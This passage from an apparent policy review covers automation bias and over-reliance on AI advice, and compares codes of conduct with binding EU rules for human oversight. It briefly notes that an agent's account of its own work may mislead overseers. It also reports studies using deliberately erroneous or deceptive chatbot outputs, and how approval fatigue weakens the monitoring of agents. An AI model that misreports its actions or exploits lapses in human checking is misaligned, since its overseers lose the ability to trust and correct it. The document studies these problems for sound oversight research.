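Time pressure has a related effect, which Shaw and Nave (2026) measured in one of the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short rationale. The time-pressure experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle.

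The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle that people attempted without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. But once people had asked for the chatbot's answer, the time limit did not make them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They did so in 72.3% of cases with the limit and 74.6% without it.

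The time limit had more effect on people who rejected the chatbot's answer. When people in a hurry consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points below the usual rate. In another 13.8%, they replaced its answer with a different wrong one. An overseer with a long queue may likewise sense that an output is wrong but not have time to work out the right answer.

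### The cost of checking

Sometimes people don't check because the effort of checking outweighs the benefit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this choice for a worker who receives drafts from an AI system. The model uses a law from search theory. If someone looks steadily for a mistake without knowing where it is, the chance that they still haven't found it decays exponentially over time.

In simplified form, let q be the share of drafts that contain a serious mistake, V the minutes spent checking each draft and λ the speed at which checking finds mistakes. Let c be the extra cost, in minutes, of missing a mistake instead of catching it. The worker chooses V to minimise the total expected cost:

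V + q × c × e^(−λV)

The best amount of time to spend checking is ln(q ÷ q†) ÷ λ, where q is the error rate and q† = 1 ÷ (λc). If q is below q†, the worker is better off not checking.

For example, suppose that every seven minutes of checking halves the chance of missing a mistake (λ = 0.1), and that a missed mistake wastes 1,000 minutes. Then q† is 1%.

| Drafts with a mistake | Best checking time | Drafts with a missed mistake |
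|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 minutes | 1% |
| 10% | 23 minutes | 1% |
| 2% | 7 minutes | 1% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the system's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a well-calibrated worker saves 23 minutes per draft but misses as many mistakes as before. Further improvement makes the result safer only once the system is so accurate that the worker stops checking.

The model can also be used to calculate the effect of miscalibrated trust. A worker who thinks 2% of drafts contain a mistake, when 10% do, will check for seven minutes instead of 23. Half the mistakes will get through, so 5% of drafts will still contain one, five times as many as with a calibrated worker.

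People seem to check an AI's answers less when checking takes more effort. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for information in videos, some with help from a deceptive AI assistant. With short videos, those with the assistant took 1.5% longer than those without one, perhaps because some became suspicious and checked. With long videos, they finished 24.1% faster, perhaps because rewatching a long video takes longer and fewer people were willing to do it.

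*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, fits this account, noting that people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. In the hiring experiment reported in *Check the box!*, how intensively people verified the system's recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. For the same reason, an explanation does little to reduce over-reliance if following it takes more effort than doing the task unaided.

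### Weak accountability

In a model like this, whether the overseer checks depends on the loss she expects to bear herself, which may be much smaller than the loss to the family or patient. If a missed mistake takes 100 minutes of her time instead of the full 1,000, and she thinks only of her own time, the error rate above which she has reason to check rises from 1% to 10%.

Shaw and Nave tested whether higher stakes for the individual would reduce over-reliance. Of 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it in 42.3% of cases, compared with 20.0% for people who had neither payment nor feedback. They also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling its right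 answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious of it.

This is one of the larger improvements in recent research, but people still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the same group received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which made the difference. Officials who screen welfare claims often receive neither such payment nor feedback.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. One explanation is that a bonus for catching errors gives supervisors little reason to look for them when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors can handle only so many cases. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

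Holding people responsible can itself reduce over-reliance. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, although later reviewers did not consider the result conclusive. But an organisation can make an overseer responsible for errors that nobody in that position could have caught. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who takes the blame when the whole system fails.

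### Fluent and confident output

A language model can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so readers lose a cue they use with people. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles, some with the chatbot and some without. Accuracy was 45.8% without it, 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

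Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. Their data show which answers people gave, but only indirectly how much people thought about them, so someone who carefully considered a wrong answer and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

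Doctors can over-rely on automated advice too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

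The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice only relative to good advice. Good advice can help considerably. In another trial in Pakistan, with 58 doctors, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore.

Neither Shaw and Nave nor the researchers in Pakistan varied how fluent or confident the wrong answers sounded, so their studies do not show whether fluency itself caused over-reliance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it is plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

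### Fading skill

People who stop doing a task themselves may lose the ability to notice when a machine does it badly. Shaw and Nave cite as an example a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may account for part of the drop.

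*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) reports more reassuring evidence from an experiment in which AI help made people better at a word-guessing game and a trivia quiz without changing their underlying cognitive abilities. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest loss, and it measured general ability rather than a practised professional skill such as spotting a growth on a screen. Skill loss in overseers is a reasonable worry with a long history in aviation, but for machine learning the evidence still comes from a few short studies.

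### Deciding first, or asking for advice

Researchers have proposed many more ways to reduce over-reliance than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which mapped earlier reviews, found that those reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked.

One remedy with experimental support is cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced it to research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One asked people to decide before seeing the advice, one showed the advice only on request, and one made people wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance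 most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

That unevenness is awkward for regulators because a forcing design may do least for the overseers who most need it. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were already better at resisting wrong answers.

Deciding first protects people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. But it can also make them cling to their own answer when the system is right. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two procedures with radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer. In the first, the radiologists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis straight away, along with figures on how well they and the AI had done earlier. They followed the AI more in the second procedure. With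 either procedure, they did better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone, because they too often rejected its advice when it was right.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. The exercise shows that people who decide first can still learn from the AI, but not that deciding first prevents over-reliance, since no student used the chatbot without ranking first.

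Deciding before seeing the system's advice takes at least as long as working without the system. In the knee trial, clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan when working alone and 9.4 seconds when they could see the AI's diagnosis. If they had to decide first, that saving would disappear. A hospital that bought the system to get through more scans would have a strong reason to let staff skip the step, and a busy clinician could enter a token answer just to see the advice.

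Advice on request interferes less with the work, but people request it often. Shaw and Nave's participants could ignore the chatbot, yet they consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the trial of doctors given faulty advice, about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Making advice optional protects people who don't ask for it from its mistakes, but they also miss its help. In Shaw and Nave's study, people who never or hardly ever used the chatbot did about as well as people who had none.

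### Marking uncertain outputs

It would take less effort to direct people's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild, Goldstein and Hofman tried this with an AI search tool that people used to compare products. When the tool highlighted possibly unreliable passages in colour, people noticed wrong information much more often and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed about the same.

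*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a similar idea with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and in three cases the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light showing the average assessment of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

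The score combines sound and flawed recommendations, so doctors may have handled the flawed ones better but rejected more of the sound ones. A traffic light can also show green for a bad recommendation, and the doctor then has two machines in agreement and even less reason to check.

A more drastic version withholds the output when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a middle range of the system's scores in which its advice misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that withholding the advice in this range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by substituting unaided answers the clinicians had already given, and clinicians who noticed the missing advice might behave differently.

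In the simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding the system's weak predictions improved joint performance when the human was better at the task than the system. When the system was better, showing all its advice worked better, because even its weak predictions could improve on the person's own decision.

### Practice and warnings

Practice on cases with known errors gives overseers experience in catching the system's mistakes, which daily work seldom provides. Baggage screeners get this practice from fake threats. Airline pilots get a related kind by flying manually from time to time, which The Straits Times mentions as one lesson from decades of cockpit automation. There is less direct evidence for AI advice. Shaw and Nave combined feedback after each puzzle with payment. Chen and colleagues gave radiologists only summary figures on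 past performance, which did not significantly improve results. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that people learn more from feedback on each mistake than from an average.

Planted errors work partly by making the system less reliable, which gives people a reason to keep watching. But overseers spend time on false cases, someone has to know the right answers, and people who have just learned that some advice may be deliberately wrong could start rejecting good advice.

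Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but they have the weakest record. All 44 doctors in the trial with faulty recommendations had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly did not eliminate over-reliance. The clinicians in the knee trial had seen examples of wrong diagnoses beforehand, and the researchers had told them not to rely on the system completely. Earlier experiments on automation also found that briefing people about the risk did not reduce their bias. In a test at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

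General warnings fail because knowing that a system sometimes errs doesn't help a person find out whether it has erred in the case at hand.

### Whether to use the tool at all

Some researchers think that none of these remedies fixes the underlying problem. They argue that people who only monitor a mostly reliable system will become complacent, and that expertise and training don't prevent this. Adding a second overseer doesn't solve it either, because people tend to make less effort when someone else shares the task. These researchers would therefore generally keep such a system out of high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. With a system that accurate, complacency would do little harm, because people would be deferring to something more accurate than they are.

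For less capable systems, they propose dividing the decision into parts and giving each entirely to a person or a machine. The machine should take only the parts it does nearly perfectly, so that nobody has to watch it, and people should have enough demanding work to stay engaged. They also allow limited use of plainly unreliable tools, arguing that people do not become complacent with them.

One example is the process New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation designed for injury claims. The corporation receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts roughly 96% of them. Its software, trained on 12 million earlier claims, can accept a straightforward claim but cannot decline one. Anything incomplete, unusual or complex goes to staff. The software may therefore pay someone who isn't entitled to the money, but it cannot wrongly refuse an injured person. Nobody has to approve its acceptances,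 so the design doesn't depend on a human checker staying alert.

This design is attractive when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. It is harder to apply at a child-welfare hotline, where wrongly investigating a family and wrongly leaving a child in danger both do serious harm. Staff who receive only the claims the software did not accept may also start to treat every claim they see as suspicious.

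A rule that a system must be clearly better than people would have kept the specialists in the knee trial from using a system that improved their accuracy. The system alone was right on about 91% of scans, while the nine specialists in sports medicine scored 96.5% without it and 98.2% with it. Clinicians from outside the specialty rose from 79.0% to 95.5%, also well above the system's score. The system and the clinicians evidently made different mistakes, and the clinicians could often tell whose answer to believe. This was a laboratory test of one diagnosis, and the display showed how accurate the system had been at each level of its score, so other tools may not do as well.

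When a system is clearly better than its overseer, the problem is under-reliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and randomly chose which doctors could use a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors lost most of what the model could have added when they decided how to use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this result as sobering for supporters of human–AI collaboration.

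The radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study showed the same pattern, and so did the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. Language models have improved a great deal since Goh's trial, so overseers will probably meet this situation more often. In that situation, a forcing design that makes people slower to accept advice would reduce accuracy, even if it led them to accept fewer wrong outputs.

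This does not establish that the doctors should be removed, because someone had already selected and written up the relevant facts in Goh's cases, which is a large part of a doctor's work with a real patient. A system that is better on average may also be worse for particular groups of cases. A deployer should therefore compare people and the system on each kind of case, and ask for human review where people improve the result. Where people consistently make the result worse, more careful reviewing is unlikely to help, and the deployer could instead give them a different part of the task, such as gathering facts that are unavailable to the system.

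### Overseeing agents

In the cases so far, the overseer judges one output at a time. AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement, so they produce a stream of outputs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the usual way of overseeing agents combines most of the known causes of over-reliance and makes them worse.

The person using an agent normally also oversees it. They want the job finished, and every safety check delays it. When the agent keeps asking for permission, usually for something harmless, people start approving without reading, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Spending half a minute on each of 200 requests takes 100 minutes, and may turn up only one that the person should refuse.

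Reading more carefully may not be enough. To judge a step, the overseer has to follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its earlier actions, across long records that appear faster than anyone can review them. The agent's description of its own work may be misleading. Checking only the final result is also unsafe, since an agent may have deleted a file or made private data public along the way. Developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance, so some of the checking has to happen while the agent is running.

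Overseers respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Developers also felt distant from code they had not written, which made even simple faults harder to find and fix. With less practice, they are then less able to oversee the next task. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI developers use people's responses to train later systems, so if those people approved things without looking, the training would reinforce poor oversight.

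One position paper recommends that developers build in pauses at important moments and design interfaces that help a person regain an overview of what the agent is doing. It also recommends that deployers train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fails and preserve time for them to practise the underlying work. Much of the paper's evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and developers' own accounts. Its argument that overseeing agents gradually damages the overseer is plausible, but testing it would require studies that follow the same people over months.

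*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the same practical limit, that people cannot approve every action. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and monitoring or batch review for other actions. Fewer requests should mean more attention for each one. The *Consensus* also recommends that agent developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. But a good record also leads people to stop checking, so overseers may need planted errors among the remaining approval requests to stay alert, and regular work without the agent to keep their skills.

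## Choosing between legal rules and codes of conduct

Planted errors, protected practice time and better displays all cost money or slow work down, so many organisations won't adopt them without outside pressure. A government can require these measures by law or leave them to codes of conduct, which are norms that developers or practitioners adopt for themselves, with or without sanctions.

### Four instruments

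Codes for developers change different things from codes for practitioners. Binding rules can apply to both groups and to the organisations they work for. In a hybrid approach, usually called co-regulation, a law sets the duty and a code or technical standard gives companies a recognised way to meet it.

| Instrument | What it can change | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for developers | How the system displays its output, and what the provider tests and publishes | The company itself, under pressure from customers and critics |
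| Code for practitioners | When a person uses the system, how they check it and whom they tell | Employers, professional bodies and sometimes courts |
| Binding rules on the system and its setting | Design, testing, staffing, time per case and access to records | Regulators and courts |
| Co-regulation | The same things, with details that experts can revise | Regulators, who take compliance with the code into account |

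A code for practitioners can require a triage nurse to read a patient's notes before accepting a computer's score, but only the hospital, which the code doesn't bind, can give her the three extra minutes that reading them takes. A code for developers might lead the provider to put the notes and the score on one screen, if the provider is willing to pay for the change, but that code doesn't bind the hospital either.

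### The case for codes

Codes of conduct can change faster than laws. A company can rewrite its own rules in weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems will apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Chatbots came into everyday use in the meantime. But codes can also become outdated. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, left its code of ethics unchanged from 1992 to 2018.

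The people who write a code may also know the work better than a legislator does, so they can fit the norms to the task. Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strengthening Trust* for content moderation, which means deciding which posts a platform removes or restricts. They drew up their code of ten principles at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, with advice from researchers, campaign groups, platforms and members of the German parliament.

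| Principle | What a platform should do |
|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Decide how far to automate each kind of decision, weighing social and political context as well as technical factors |
| Responsible delegation | Delegate only to systems that independent audits have found accurate, and have a person decide on posts that may be criminal |
| Emergency intervention | Give staff a stop or pause control and a clear procedure for using it |
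| Complex content | Send irony, religious symbols and politically sensitive posts to a person |
| Interface and support | Test the interface with its users, blur distressing images and offer psychological care |
| Data and context | Use only the context data needed to judge a post |
| Fairness | Commission independent bias audits and publish error rates by group |
| Training | Teach moderators how the systems work, and give them supervision and time to reflect |
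| Feedback | Let moderators flag the system's errors, and let users appeal to a person |
| Transparency | Explain individual decisions and publish figures on wrong and reversed ones |

Much of this would be hard to put in a statute. For example, the list of signs that a post is too complex for a machine is supposed to be public and to grow as users and moderators suggest additions. The code also keeps responsibility for the system's fairness with the organisation rather than the moderators it trains, an issue that many oversight policies ignore.

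The code is weaker on measurement. It considers a system mature enough to take over a task if, among other things, audits show "very low" error rates, but it gives no figure. It recommends random checks on what the platform delegates, and benchmarks for posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up. It does not recommend testing how often moderators accept the system's mistakes, so a platform could follow all ten principles without learning whether its staff over-rely on the system.

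The code is voluntary and sets no penalties, but some of its requirements are binding because they repeat existing law. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding users' appeals by purely automated means. A platform that ignored the code would still have to meet that duty, but it could drop the usability tests and the random checks without breaking any promise.

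Professional codes can have more force because a doctor or lawyer belongs to a body that can investigate them and, in serious cases, end their career. They also sign their work, so the body knows whom to hold responsible. This discipline can cover the use of a new tool immediately, because professionals have a duty to check their work no matter what produced the draft.

### What codes have achieved

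McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading a code of ethics affects developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, such as how much user data to collect, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

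The researchers found no significant difference between people who had the code of conduct and people who did not on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 without it.

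The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more between the two groups of professionals. The comparison group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to that assurance. The company was imaginary, so participants could not lose their jobs over their decisions. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

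A code for overseers might do more good if it described actual wrong decisions and how someone could have caught them. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A real case with known consequences seems to have influenced students more than a page of principles, though those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

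The Volkswagen scandal also shows how little a code can do for people without power. Engineers raised objections to the software with management but did not go to the authorities.

Companies' promises have a similarly mixed record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on 30 indicators, using only information the companies had published. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

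A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence, and some may have done what they promised without disclosing it. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since the company may have promised what it already did. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promises, they can't put much pressure on it when it hasn't. A code should therefore at least require its signatories to publish evidence that others can check.

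Developers write norms even when the law doesn't require them to, but these norms mostly protect people close to the work. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 files in which software projects give instructions to AI coding agents. They found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects, most often about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. In the 702 samples they read closely, the statements mainly concerned developers, maintainers and other project members, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect society and end users. This focus is partly to be expected in instructions for writing code, but a family scored by a risk model has no one in the project to represent its interests.

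Lawyers work under a code backed by sanctions, which was tested in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by it when the court questioned whether the decisions existed. Court rules already required lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing, so the judge did not need a new rule about AI.

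The problem continued after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from more than 100 entries in May 2025 to more than 500 by the end of that year, though many of the people involved had no lawyer and so were not subject to professional discipline.

This growth does not show that sanctions fail, because far more people were using chatbots, and judges and opponents had learned to look for false citations. Measuring the effect of sanctions would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain an invented case, and nobody has that figure. Still, sanctions have not been enough to stop people from making a mistake they could have caught by looking up the case.

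### The case for binding rules

Most known causes of over-reliance lie in the design of the system or the organisation of the work, which overseers do not control. Providers and deployers control these, but they bear only part of the harm when a decision goes wrong. The rest falls on decision subjects, who have no say in the contract between provider and deployer.

Competition can also discourage providers from following a voluntary code. Suppose two providers sell triage software, and one adds a step that makes nurses look at the patient's notes first. If the step takes an extra minute per patient, hospitals with long queues may buy the other product, even if both providers would prefer that everyone include the step. A legal rule that binds both providers removes the careful one's disadvantage.

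But a binding rule can also require the wrong thing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that legislators worried about an algorithm's failings often just add a person to the process. More than forty government policies in the United States require some human oversight or involvement. The paper calls the mistake of just adding a person the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining a person and a machine creates problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias, although the lists suggest that it yields the strengths of both.

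They propose that law should regulate the person and the machine as a single system, starting by specifying the person's role. That role may be to correct errors, take over when the machine fails, give reasons, treat the decision subject with dignity, accept responsibility, slow the process down, or simply keep a job in human hands.

These purposes call for different arrangements. Someone who must catch errors needs time, information and practice, while someone who explains a decision to a family needs to understand it but may have no power to change it. If a statute requires "human oversight" without stating its purpose, an inspector cannot tell whether the arrangement works, and a deployer can meet the requirement by appointing someone whose only real function is to take the blame.

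The law also influences whether people are involved in automated decisions even when it does not mention human involvement. Crootof and colleagues give liability rules and regulatory arbitrage as examples. If a country has strict rules for fully automated decisions and lenient ones for the rest, a company can add a nominal human reviewer to escape the strict rules, even though legislators never asked for a reviewer.

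Crootof and colleagues look for better models in the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have long dealt with people and machines together. They group the lessons under technological design, human dynamics and organisational dynamics. For a child-welfare hotline, technological design would cover what the screen shows and when. Regulators would have to look beyond the software to address human dynamics, such as the screener's training, fatigue and opportunities to practise, and organisational dynamics, such as staffing and whether a supervisor welcomes or punishes an override.

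American railway law shows that legal rules can be quite specific. Federal rules on train-control systems name over-reliance as a hazard that designers must address. Designers must give operators active functions to perform, feedback on the results of their actions, and advance warning when they will need to act. They must also even out operators' workload. These rules don't depend on the operator's character or good intentions.

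The three authors disagree about how useful people and algorithms are and take no collective position on which decisions to automate. They argue that, whether a legislator wants more human involvement or less, it is a mistake to require a person and ignore the conditions in which that person works.

### Objections to binding rules

Legislators may not know enough yet to write good legal rules. Researchers measure appropriate reliance in several incompatible ways, and a design that helps people with one system can harm them with another. For example, a law that required every overseer to answer before seeing the system's advice would probably reduce accuracy wherever the system is better than the person.

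This objection is strong against prescribing a particular design but much weaker against a duty to test. A deployer can measure how often its staff accept planted errors without knowing which display works best, and the results would help fill the gap in knowledge. The gap also affects codes, because developers who don't know what reduces over-reliance can't put it in a code.

Organisations may also meet the formal requirements of a rule without serving its purpose. A deployer can appoint a reviewer, give her a certificate and log her approvals, and she may still approve everything without reading it. Nobody knows how common this will be under the AI Act, because its oversight duties don't apply yet. Transparency duties can fail in a similar way. *On the path to the future*, an article on transparency in the draft AI Act, describes "strategic" opacity, in which a company complies with a disclosure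 rule by publishing so much that readers can't find what matters.

The best reply to concerns about box-ticking is to inspect results as well as paperwork. Inspectors can check what share of planted errors the staff caught, which a certificate doesn't show. Deployers might then coach their staff for the test, but that does less harm if the test resembles the work, as it does in baggage screening. Codes of conduct don't avoid box-ticking either. Kettemann and colleagues warn that platforms should not use their own risk matrix as a "checkbox" solution.

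Legal rules also cost money to follow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the EU's 2026 amendments only gained time. EU legislators partly agree about the burden, conceding in the preamble to those amendments that delays in standards and national arrangements made compliance more expensive than they had expected.

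If 34 people each judged 50 cases in a test with planted errors, at five minutes per case, the test would take about 142 hours of staff time. A large hospital group could spare that time every year, but a small clinic could not. The provider should therefore run the full test once and share the results with all its customers. Each deployer would then need only a smaller check to see whether its own staff and workload produce very different results.

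Finally, rules can freeze designs. For example, a statute that specifies a particular screen or procedure can keep it in use after better ones appear. Legislators can avoid this by stating the required result in the statute and leaving the method to a document that is easier to revise.

The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin, until their design changes significantly. This spares providers the cost of rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason not to change those products. Suppose a provider learns that its display misleads nurses. If correcting the display counts as a significant change, the provider must then meet all the high-risk requirements, which it could avoid by leaving the fault in place. Legislators could fix this by letting providers make changes that reduce over-reliance without losing the exemption.

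### Rules that leave the details to a code

Most of these replies combine a law that sets out what organisations must achieve with a separate document that explains how. *On the path to the future* argues for this kind of co-regulation and against leaving transparency to companies. When the European Commission's expert group drafted ethics guidelines in 2018, commenters asked what would happen to developers who ignored the guidelines. The Commission answered that they were purely voluntary. Developers could therefore limit transparency to suit their commercial interests, and anyone who wanted reasons for an automated decision would depend on the developer's goodwill.

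The article discusses the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final Act contains binding transparency duties. But the article's central point still holds for any matter the law leaves to codes. It also recommends "inclusive" co-regulation, in which the people affected by decisions have a say alongside the companies.

The AI Act relies on co-regulation through harmonised standards. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. Once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. This gives providers certainty, and regulators do not have to work out from scratch what "effective" oversight means for every product. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* explains that the Act defines outcomes in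 very broad terms, while the standards are meant to give companies a clear list of what to do.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the list may come late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Co-regulation should combine the force of law with the speed of a code, but the delay in producing these standards was one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

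Codes of practice have less legal weight than these standards. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, can point to an approved code of practice to show that they comply. But the code does not create a presumption that they do, so the regulator is freer to disagree.

The 2026 amendments add another hybrid. When the EU's AI Office investigates a company under its direct supervision, the company can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can fine it and impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. Like the promises to the White House, these commitments begin voluntarily, but the Office decides whether they are good enough and can enforce them.

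Co-regulation works only if the legal duty applies even without a code. If a law takes effect only when a standard is ready, the people writing the standard can delay the law by working slowly. The regulator also needs the power to reject a weak draft. Otherwise, the companies that supply most of the experts could write a standard that requires only what they already do.

### Where EU law stands in December 2026

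According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems that pose little or no risk. Most duties that bear on over-reliance, including instructions for deployers and human oversight, apply to the second level, "high risk". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties.

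| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-made content for systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
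| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts |

The first four rows apply now. Companies that use a banned practice risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But enforcement is uneven. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, most member states were likely to miss the August 2026 deadline for setting up the authorities that enforce the Act.

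The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. This change may matter less than it seems, since general training and warnings have a poor record of reducing over-reliance. But it removes a possible basis for asking deployers to show that their overseers can catch errors.

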